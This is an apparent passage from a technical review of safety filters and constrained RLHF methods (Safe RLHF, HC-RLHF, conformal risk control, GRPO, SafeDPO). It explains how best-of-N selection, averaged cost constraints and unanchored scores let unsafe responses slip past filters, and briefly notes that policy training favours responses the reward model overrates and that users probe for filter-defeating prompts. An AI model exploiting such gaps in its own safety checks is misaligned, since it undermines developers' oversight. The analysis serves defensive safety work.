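A cut-off chosen on single responses becomes too lenient when the system draws N responses and checks only the highest-scoring one. Every score contains some error, and that response is especially likely to be one that the reward model overrates. This selection error affects anchored scores as well as ordinary ones.

Suppose every response to a difficult prompt is unacceptable, but the reward model wrongly scores 10% of them above zero. With a cut-off of zero, a single draw passes 10% of the time. If the system instead draws 16 responses independently and returns the highest-scoring one if it passes, it returns nothing only when all 16 score zero or less, which has probability 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19. It therefore returns an unacceptable response 81% of the time.

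Rho and Lee raise the cut-off to cancel this effect. All N scores are at or below τ with probability [F(τ)]^N, and they choose τ so that this equals the probability for one draw at a cut-off of zero:

[F(τ)]^N = F(0), so F(τ) = F(0)^(1/N).

If F(0) = 0.9 and N = 16, then F(τ) = 0.9^(1/16) ≈ 0.993, so the new cut-off τ is at the 99.3rd percentile of the scores.

| Draws (N) | Unacceptable response passes a cut-off of zero | Percentile of the adjusted cut-off |
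|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90th |
| 4 | 34% | 97.4th |
| 16 | 81% | 99.3rd |
| 32 | 97% | 99.7th |

With the adjusted cut-off, the chance of a false acceptance on this prompt stays at 10% for every N.

A calibration curve would make the adjustment unnecessary if it were accurate for each prompt separately, because the losing responses would then add no information about the winner's safety beyond its own score. But developers usually fit one curve to many prompts. The same score then means a high chance of safety on an easy prompt and a low chance on a hard one, and the curve gives a probability in between.

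A larger N makes this worse because unsafe responses to hard prompts get more chances to pass the filter. Suppose 90% of responses are safe on nine out of ten prompts, none are safe on the tenth, and the filter passes 80% of safe responses and 10% of unsafe ones. With one draw, the user receives an unsafe response on 1.9% of prompts. With 16 draws and a random choice among the responses that pass, the figure rises to 9.4%, and almost all of the increase comes from the hard prompts.

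### What the adjusted cut-off achieved

Rho and Lee tested the adjustment in their film-review simulation. A language model with 270 million parameters wrote the continuations, and positive ones counted as acceptable. With a cut-off of zero, false acceptances rose from 104 with one draw to 210 with 32 draws, even though the average quality of the chosen responses improved.

The adjusted system worked in two rounds. It drew 16 responses and stopped if the best scored above 0.599. Otherwise it drew 16 more and accepted the best of all 32 only if it scored above 0.748. In the table, "acceptable" is the positive class, so recall is the share of acceptable responses that the system accepted. The text describes 1,000 held-out prompts, but the published counts for each system add up to 2,000.

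| | Best of 32, cut-off of zero | Two rounds of 16, cut-off of zero | Two rounds of 16, adjusted cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 210 | 225 | 63 |
| Acceptable responses rejected | 74 | 73 | 548 |
| Precision | 88.0% | 87.0% | 94.3% |
| Recall | 95.4% | 95.4% | 65.7% |

The middle column shows that the higher cut-offs caused the improvement, since splitting the draws into rounds did not reduce false acceptances by itself. The recall figures suggest a larger downside than Rho and Lee describe. They call it small because the average true quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466, but the adjusted system rejected 474 more acceptable responses while avoiding 147 false acceptances. It is therefore an improvement only if a false acceptance is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a false rejection, which is surely true for drug doses but may not be for film reviews.

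The baseline in this experiment already used a score anchored by the outside option. The drop from 210 to 63 is therefore evidence about selection error, not about the advantage of an anchored score over an ordinary Bradley-Terry one. The experiment did not test safety, and it did not compare the formula with a higher cut-off tuned directly on labelled winners, which might have done as well.

Anyone who uses the formula will need a lot of data from hard prompts. Rho and Lee calibrate on prompts where their reward model scores at most one response in 150 above zero, so F(0) is at least 0.993. For N = 32, at most about one calibration score in 4,800 then exceeds the adjusted cut-off. Even with 15,000 responses from 100 hard prompts, the cut-off would depend on the top three or so scores.

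Checking in rounds also creates more than one chance for an unacceptable response to pass. With F(0) = 0.9, the first 16 responses all fail with probability 0.9. The next 16 all fail the second, higher cut-off with probability 0.9^(1/2) ≈ 0.95. The chance of a false acceptance is therefore 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 15%, compared with the intended 10%. With eight rounds of four, the chance is about 25%. Using the final, strictest cut-off in every round brings it back to 10%, but the system stops early less often.

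A simpler approach is to run best-of-N on several hundred prompts, have annotators label only the winning response to each, and fit the calibration curve to those labels. The labels then include the selection error, whatever its size, and the developer doesn't have to assume that the draws are independent. However, the developer has to repeat the work whenever N changes.

### Guarantees from conformal methods

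Choosing the cut-off that looks best on a finite sample tends to make its errors look smaller than they are. Conformal risk control corrects for this and gives a guarantee on the average error rate. *CORA* (2026), which uses it to decide when an AI agent may act on a phone, gives a simple rule. For a filter, the developer takes n labelled cases and chooses the most lenient cut-off for which

(number of unsafe responses accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

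where α is the highest acceptable rate. The added 1 treats the next, unlabelled case as if it were a failure. With 1,000 labelled responses and α = 1%, the cut-off may let through at most nine unsafe ones. The strict cut-off in the earlier table let through ten, so it narrowly fails.

The guarantee holds regardless of the reward model's quality, but with a useless score the system can meet it only by withholding nearly everything. The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the labelled cases and the new one could be swapped without changing the probabilities. Eight responses to the same prompt don't count as eight separate cases, because they share an offset. The developer can instead treat each prompt as one case and ask whether the system's final output for it was unsafe. This also accounts for selection error, since the final output is the winner of best-of-N.

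*SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which applies the same method to translations into formal logic, sets out several limits that matter for safety:

- The rate is a share of all cases, not of accepted ones. If a filter accepts only 10% of responses, a guarantee of 1% overall allows 10% of the accepted responses to be unsafe.
- The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration samples, so a particular cut-off can exceed the limit.
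- No sample of n cases can certify a rate below 1/(n + 1). With 200 prompts, the lowest possible limit is about 0.5%, and certifying one unsafe output in 10,000 would take at least 9,999 labelled prompts without a single failure.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies conformal methods to a model's score for how bad a response is. It filters out responses that score above a cut-off and controls measures of the worst outcomes, not just the average. Its guarantee covers any way of choosing among the remaining responses, including taking the highest-scoring one. An upper confidence bound also limits the chance that a particular cut-off is too lenient, but the bound is exact only as the sample grows large. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that controlling risk on average usually permits a tighter limit than controlling it with high probability.

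These guarantees all assume that new cases are exchangeable with the labelled sample. If monitors calibrated on WildChat flag two or three times as many benign messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the two collections are not exchangeable, and a rate certified on one is a poor guide to the rate on the other. Users who search for prompts that defeat the filter break the assumption deliberately. A developer also breaks it by training the policy against the same score, because training favours responses that the reward model overrates, and the labelled sample came from the policy before that training.

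## Enforcing the boundary when training the policy

A filter with a good cut-off withholds unsafe responses, but the parent then gets no answer. Developers therefore also train the policy to stay on the safe side of the boundary. Even if a cost model puts zero exactly at the boundary, training can fail to enforce it, most commonly because the costs of many responses are averaged.

### From every response to the average

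In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues start with the requirement a developer would want. The policy should earn as much reward for helpfulness as possible, and every response it can produce should have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible response, so they replace it with a requirement on the average:

maximise J_R = E[R(x, y)] subject to J_C = E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0.

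E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses, and the developer can raise d to make the limit stricter.

Suppose 90% of the policy's responses have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of +5. The average cost is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4, so with d = 0 the policy satisfies the constraint although one response in ten is unsafe. At these costs, it could satisfy the constraint with up to one in six responses unsafe. If further training lowered the cost of the safe responses to −10, that limit would rise to two in three. Lowering the cost of responses that are already safe therefore lets the policy produce more unsafe ones and still satisfy the constraint.

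Dai and colleagues introduce d to control how often the policy produces harmful responses, but the share of unsafe responses that d permits also depends on the size of the costs. With d = 0.5, if each safe response has a cost of −1 and each unsafe response has a cost of +5, at most 8% of responses can be unsafe. If the unsafe responses have a cost of only +0.1, the limit is 45%.

A developer can limit the share of unsafe responses directly by replacing each cost with 1 if it is above zero and 0 otherwise. The average cost then equals that share, and safe responses no longer have negative costs that offset the unsafe ones. But this penalty, like a bare safety label, doesn't distinguish a slight overdose from a massive one.

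### How the multiplier works

Dai and colleagues enforce the average constraint with the Lagrangian method, which turns it into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the multiplier:

min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R + λ J_C.

Training alternates between two steps. With λ held fixed, the policy learns to maximise R − λC. Then λ rises if the average cost, J_C, is above zero and falls if it is below zero. A common rule is λ ← max(0, λ + ηJ_C), where η is a step size. With η = 0.5 and λ = 1, an average cost of 0.8 raises λ to 1.4. If the average cost is −0.4 at the next update, λ falls to 1.2.

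Suppose the policy has only two answers to the dosing question. The fluent answer that recommends an overdose has a reward of 6 and a cost of 5, and the advice to ring a pharmacist has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time and the KL penalty has β = 1, the optimal policy gives the overdose answer with odds of e^(5 − 6λ) to 1.

| λ | Share of overdoses | Average cost | Next change in λ |
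|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.61 | Rises |
| 1.10 | 17% | 0 | None |
| 2 | 0.1% | −0.99 | Falls |

The multiplier λ settles at about 1.10, where one answer in six recommends an overdose. As long as overdoses earn more reward than safe answers, the method keeps lowering λ until overdoses take up all the slack that the safe answers create in the constraint.

### What Safe RLHF achieved

The measured results were much better than this example might suggest. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, in three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Each response was counted separately, so very safe answers could not offset harmful ones.

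Human evaluators also preferred the final model. Its Elo rating, computed from head-to-head comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gains can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also introduced new prompts, annotations and cost models. The final model still gave harmful responses to about one in 41 evaluation prompts (2.45%), although many of those prompts were designed to provoke harm.

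To test whether adjusting the multiplier helped, Dai and colleagues also trained policies on R − νC with seven fixed weights ν from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but their gains were still smaller than Safe RLHF's in GPT-4 evaluations.

The gap may partly reflect which weights they tried. If the multiplier settles at some value, a fixed weight of the same size has the same optimal policy. In the dosing example, a weight of 1 gives 27% overdoses and a weight of 2 gives 0.1%, so trying only whole numbers would miss the rates in between. An adjustable multiplier has the practical advantage of finding the intermediate value without a search, but the resulting policy still satisfies the constraint only on average.

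### Penalising only violations

Pandit and colleagues object that the multiplier needs continual adjustment during training. In Certifiable Safe RLHF, they replace it with a fixed weight λ and a rectified penalty, which applies only when the policy exceeds its cost limit:

maximise J_R − λ max(J_C, 0).

J_C is again an average, here the average cost minus the limit. They say that this enforces safety in expectation, not for each sample. The policy with 10% unsafe responses has J_C = −0.4 and receives no penalty. In this case the rectified penalty protects users less than a positive multiplier would, because once the average is within the limit, training stops penalising even the responses with a cost of +5.

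The cost model reduces the problem because it outputs a probability between 0 and 1, so a safe response can't have a large negative cost. If the average cost is at most 0.05, at most 10% of responses can have a cost above 0.5.

Pandit and colleagues also prove that the exact optimum exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. This minimum λ appears to be half as large as it should be when rewards can be negative. Suppose an unsafe answer has a reward of R_max and exceeds the limit by 1.5ε, while a safe answer has a reward of −R_max and just meets the limit. With λ = R_max/ε, always giving the unsafe answer gains 2R_max in reward and loses only 1.5R_max to the penalty, so the optimum exceeds the limit by 1.5ε. Doubling the minimum λ fixes the bound. In any case, they train with a moderate λ chosen without using R_max, so the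 theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy they tested stays within ε of the limit.

On 1,172 prompts, including attempts to trick the model into unsafe answers, human evaluators found that policy's response more harmless than Safe RLHF's 677 times and less harmless 455 times, with 40 ties. But the two policies also had different cost models, and replacing the cost model alone had already made Safe RLHF's policy safer. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the rectified penalty contributed.

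The penalty becomes stricter if training applies the maximum before averaging. Rectified Policy Optimization does this for each prompt, so harmless answers about crayons can't offset harmful answers about drugs. A developer could go further and apply the maximum to each response's cost. The table compares the three versions for two equally common prompts. Every crayon answer has a cost of −3, and each dosing answer has a cost of −1 if it is safe and +5 if it is not.

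| Where training applies the maximum | Penalty if 10% of dosing answers are unsafe | Penalty if 40% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| To the overall average | 0 | 0 |
| To each prompt's average | 0 | 0.7 |
| To each response's cost | 0.25 | 1.0 |

Rectifying by prompt detects a prompt where unsafe responses dominate the average, but misses one where 10% of the responses are unsafe. Only rectifying each response detects both.

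Pandit and colleagues argue against enforcing safety for every sample, because a constraint on the worst possible response would make optimisation brittle. This is a good argument against a hard constraint, but a weaker one against the last row of the table, which is still an average and as easy to estimate as the average cost. The main drawback of that row is that it depends more on the cost model, since every safe response that the model wrongly scores above zero adds to the penalty.

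### Testing the policy before release

All these methods estimate the average cost from a limited sample, so a policy may meet the limit on its training prompts by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with HC-RLHF, which adds a pessimistic constraint during training and a statistical test afterwards.

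The developer first sets aside part of the prompts. Training on the rest requires

mean cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit and K depends on the sample sizes and the required confidence. The trained policy then answers the m held-out prompts, and the developer calculates an upper bound on its average cost from Student's t-distribution:

upper bound = mean cost + t × (standard deviation) / √m.

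If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model or collect more data. The method has at most a chosen probability, such as 10%, of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit. This guarantee assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution and that users' prompts resemble the held-out ones.

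The policy with 10% unsafe responses fails this test with 20 held-out prompts but passes with 1,000. Its costs have a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.8, so at 90% confidence the upper bound is about 0.13 with 20 prompts and −0.33 with 1,000. It passes on the larger sample because its true average is below zero. More data reduces the sampling error, but the low costs of safe responses still offset the high costs of unsafe ones in the average.

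The pessimistic constraint can help with this, because a mixture of very safe and very unsafe responses has a large standard deviation. With the settings Chittepu and colleagues recommend (a batch of 64 responses and 4,000 held-out prompts), K is about 0.69. The left side of the training constraint is then −0.4 + 0.69 × 1.8 ≈ 0.84, so this policy would violate a limit of zero. The standard deviation also increases with differences among safe responses, so the constraint can penalise a policy for making some of its safe answers even safer.

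The cost limit in Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, τ = 0, is a more serious problem. They train their cost model on comparisons alone, without the label terms that anchor Safe RLHF's costs. Comparisons don't determine the costs' offset, so zero doesn't mark the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. They report that 97–99% of HC-RLHF's responses were safe, but they used the same unanchored zero to decide which responses counted as safe.

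The statistical part worked as intended. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an allowed failure probability of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects policies that exceed the limit.

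Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF were each run once at each of five limits from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared their responses to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's response more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29.

A developer can get a more useful guarantee from the same test by having annotators label the held-out responses as safe or unsafe and bounding the unsafe share. This guarantee doesn't depend on where the cost model's zero lies, because the labels set the boundary. Chittepu and colleagues suggest Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative to the t-distribution, and it doesn't assume normality when the values are bounded. If annotators label 1% of 4,000 independent responses unsafe, the true share is at most 2.7% with 90% confidence.

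### When a few failures are far worse than the rest

A constraint on the average cost also requires the size of each cost to be accurate. A cost model can rank every response correctly and put each one on the correct side of zero, yet still get the average badly wrong.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) studies this problem mainly in robots. A robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to hit another soon afterwards, so total costs have a heavy tail, with a few runs having far higher costs than the rest. Li and colleagues argue that a Bradley-Terry cost model tends to produce a more symmetric distribution and therefore underestimates the average cost.

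Suppose a robot makes five runs, and the true costs are measured from the limit, so that positive values are unsafe.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | −10 | −8 | −5 | 3 | 60 | 8 |
| Learned cost | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.3 |

The learned costs have the right order and signs, but their average is below zero, so training would accept a policy that is far over the limit.

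In principle, the votes could reveal how far apart the costs are, because Bradley-Terry gaps correspond to vote shares. But gaps of 20 and 57 both predict a unanimous vote, so no realistic number of votes would distinguish them. In the robot and driving experiments, the researchers simulated the annotators from the true costs and assumed they made no mistakes. The data therefore contained the order of the runs and their safety labels, but not the size of the gaps.

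Li and colleagues correct the underestimate with a margin δ, which they call a dead zone. The cost model's usual loss for an unsafe run is −log σ(C). They replace it with

−log σ(C − δ),

and leave the loss for safe runs unchanged. An unsafe run with a cost of zero now gets an upward push of σ(δ) instead of 0.5, which is 0.73 for δ = 1. At a cost of 3, the push is 0.12 instead of 0.05. Training therefore keeps raising the costs of unsafe runs after the ordinary loss has almost stopped.

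The margin also moves the boundary when annotators disagree. If half of them label a response unsafe, the label terms alone put its cost at δ/2 instead of zero. With δ = 1, a response gets a cost of zero when 41% of annotators would call it unsafe. This makes the cost model more cautious, which may be what the developer wants.

The full method has two further parts. The first is a loss term that encourages the cost model to spread its outputs, so that the policy gets a clearer signal. On one navigation task, the policy trained without this term still met the cost limit, but its final return (the total reward for the task) fell from 23.4 to 20.7. The second is a stage of online labelling. Of the 20,000 labels, 18,000 come from runs collected in advance and 2,000 come from the policy's runs during training. The method adjusts δ so that the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled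 share.

### How the dead zone performed

Li and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks. They compared it with the standard Bradley-Terry cost model from Safe RLHF and with an oracle, a policy trained on the true costs. The table gives the average true cost over five training runs.

| Task | Cost limit | True-cost oracle | Dead zone | Standard Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
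| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 4.66 | 5.58 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.62 | 4.91 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 4.85 | 5.89 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 18.50 | 26.97 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 34.86 | 41.85 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 37.51 | 50.78 |

The dead-zone policy stayed within the limit on all six tasks, while the standard policy exceeded it on five. The oracle slightly exceeded it on three, so exact compliance is difficult even with perfect information. The extra safety usually reduced performance. On Push, the dead-zone policy's return was 3.20, compared with 4.77 for the oracle and 4.09 for the standard policy, but on Goal it almost matched the oracle.

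The dead zone explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers removed the online labels, the average cost rose to 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, over the limit on both. A developer who copied only the new loss, with a fixed δ of 1, might still get an unsafe policy.

In two simulated motorway tasks with a cost limit of 0.1, the dead-zone policy had costs of 0.07 and 0.08, while the standard policy exceeded the limit on both.

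The evidence for language models is much weaker. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on the Safe RLHF data and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The dead-zone policy had a harmlessness win rate of 82.1%, against 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and its helpfulness win rate was also slightly higher. The experiment had no true cost to compare with. Both policies' average learned costs were about −3, well below the limit, so the experiment doesn't test whether the dead zone prevents a violation that the standard model would miss. An average of −3 also doesn't rule out unsafe responses, since a policy with 90% of its responses at −4 and 10% at +5 has an average of −3.1.

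It is also unclear whether the harm from language-model responses has the same kind of tail. A single answer doesn't lead to a series of collisions, although an answer recommending a fatal dose can do far more harm than a hundred answers with slightly wrong doses. The developer would need estimates of how harmful the responses are, which safe-or-unsafe labels don't provide.

### Is a heavier tail an accurate one?

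Li and colleagues prove that the dead-zone loss gives a strictly larger probability of exceeding any positive cost than the ordinary loss. The result holds for every positive δ, however large, so it can't show that the learned tail matches the true one.

The proof considers the safety loss alone and treats each run's cost as a separate number. Under these assumptions, after many training steps, the ordinary loss raises an unsafe run's cost roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, and the dead-zone loss gives the same value plus δ. The dead zone therefore mainly raises the cost of every unsafe run by about δ, whether the run is slightly unsafe or disastrous, so the tail becomes larger without changing its shape much.

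In the example with five runs, adding 1 to the learned costs of the two unsafe runs raises the average learned cost from −0.3 to 0.1, which correctly puts the policy over the limit. If the true cost of the last run were 15 instead of 60, the true average would be −1, which is within the limit. But the order of the runs and their labels would be the same, so the learned costs would be the same too, and training would wrongly reject the policy. No choice of δ gives the right answer in both cases. Adjusting δ to match the share of unsafe runs doesn't help, because two runs in five are unsafe in both.

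On the robot tasks, the researchers could compare the learned costs with the true distribution using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. With δ = 1, the distance was 16.8 on Goal, compared with 42.7 for the standard model, and 44.3 on Button, compared with 78.8. The tails became more accurate but were still fairly inaccurate. With δ = 2, the distance increased again and the policy became too cautious. A developer with only human labels couldn't calculate these distances to choose δ.

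For a language model, the developer can avoid much of the difficulty by limiting the share of unsafe responses, which safety labels measure directly. If some failures are far worse than others, the developer can set a separate, stricter limit for those.

### When every response in the group is unsafe

A different way to lose the boundary comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, and the algorithm turns each score r into an advantage:

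advantage = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Suppose four responses have anchored scores of −3, −4, −5 and −6, so all are unsafe. Subtracting their mean of −4.5 and dividing by their standard deviation of 1.12 gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training therefore makes the first two responses more probable, even though they are unsafe. Four safe responses with scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3 would get the same advantages.

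Subtracting the mean acts like any other offset and leaves the average update over many samples unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the average update because it removes the size of the differences between scores. Safe responses with scores of 3.03, 3.02, 3.01 and 3.00 also get advantages from +1.34 to −1.34, so a trivial difference between good answers has as much influence as one that crosses the boundary.

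The developer has to update the multiplier λ using the raw costs. Normalised costs average zero in every group, so using them would leave λ unchanged however unsafe the policy is. The developer can also set an unsafe response's advantage to zero whenever it is positive. The four overdoses would then get 0, 0, −0.45 and −1.34, and training would discourage the worst two without reinforcing the others. The policy still needs safe answers to learn from, so if it almost never produces one, the developer can first train it on written examples, such as advice to ring a pharmacist.

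### When the preferred response is unsafe

DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, its loss is

−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. In the dangerous world, where all four dosing answers recommend an overdose, annotators prefer A to B, so DPO can make A more probable. Sometimes both responses become less probable and the policy shifts toward other responses, but the loss doesn't ensure that those are safe.

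Several variants add safety judgements to the comparisons. Constrained DPO (C-DPO) ranks responses by R − λC and adjusts λ as the Lagrangian method does, so it also constrains the average of C. Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization (BFPO) trains on a single ranking that combines helpfulness preferences and safety labels. SafeDPO uses safety labels to edit the preference pairs.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | SafeDPO's treatment |
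|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keep the pair |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keep the pair |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap the two |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drop the pair |

These rules stop training from favouring an unsafe response over a safe one. In the dangerous world, however, they would drop every pair, so the policy would get no training signal against the overdose that all four answers recommend. The developer could add a safe answer to each set to create usable pairs, or use a loss that penalises unsafe responses individually.

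Direct methods can compete with reinforcement learning. Pandit and colleagues also compared their policy with one trained using SACPO, which applies DPO in steps. Evaluators found their policy more harmless on 554 prompts and less harmless on 509, with 109 ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Keeping preferences and safety labels separate

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) combines a DPO-style loss with a separate loss for safety labels. Its method, PRESA, learns to control simulated robots and vehicles from recorded behaviour. Annotators choose which of two segments of behaviour performs the task better, and label each segment safe or unsafe. PRESA keeps a comparison even if the preferred segment is unsafe, and relies on the safety label to discourage the unsafe behaviour.

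The safety part gives each segment a score ψ, much as KTO does for a response. If z is the average score in the data and y is +1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one, the policy classifies the segment correctly with probability

p = σ(y(ψ − z)).

A safe segment that scores 2 above the average has p = 0.88, and an unsafe segment with the same score has p = 0.12. Gong and colleagues define a policy as acceptable if p reaches a chosen threshold on every segment, but their training objective requires only the average of p to reach it, a relaxation that Safe RLHF also makes. With a threshold of 0.85, a policy with p = 0.99 on 90% of segments and 0.05 on the other 10% would satisfy the constraint, because its average is 0.896.

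On 17 representative tasks with simulated feedback, PRESA kept its cost within the limit on 14, while a version of Safe RLHF adapted to these tasks was clearly within the limit on only four. Two simpler baselines show how hard it is to filter by safety. One imitated only the safe segments and met the limit on seven tasks. The other treated a segment as good only if it was both safe and preferred, and everything else as bad. It usually met the limit, but mainly by doing very little, and it earned almost no reward.

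The threshold had to be strict. On a drone task, the cost was more than twice the limit with a threshold of 0.55, 13% over with 0.85, and within the limit only with 0.95. The reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54. A developer would have to find a suitable value by trial, because the threshold isn't a limit on how often the drone behaves unsafely.

Gong and colleagues also tested PRESA with real annotators on two driving tasks. Evaluators judged 85% of its behaviour safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on a single overall preference and 63% for the adapted Safe RLHF. This supports collecting the two judgements separately. However, the researchers evaluated only ten trajectories per method for each of three random seeds, so the 8-point difference between PRESA and the single-preference policy is uncertain.

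The paper offers a proof that the average of p on the recorded data is close to its average over all data from the same source. It concludes that a policy that looks safe in training will remain safe in use. But the proof covers only behaviour drawn from the original source, and a trained policy generates new behaviour. The same problem applies to a chatbot trained on recorded responses. To check whether it is safe, the developer has to sample new responses from the finished policy, have annotators label them, and count how many are unsafe.
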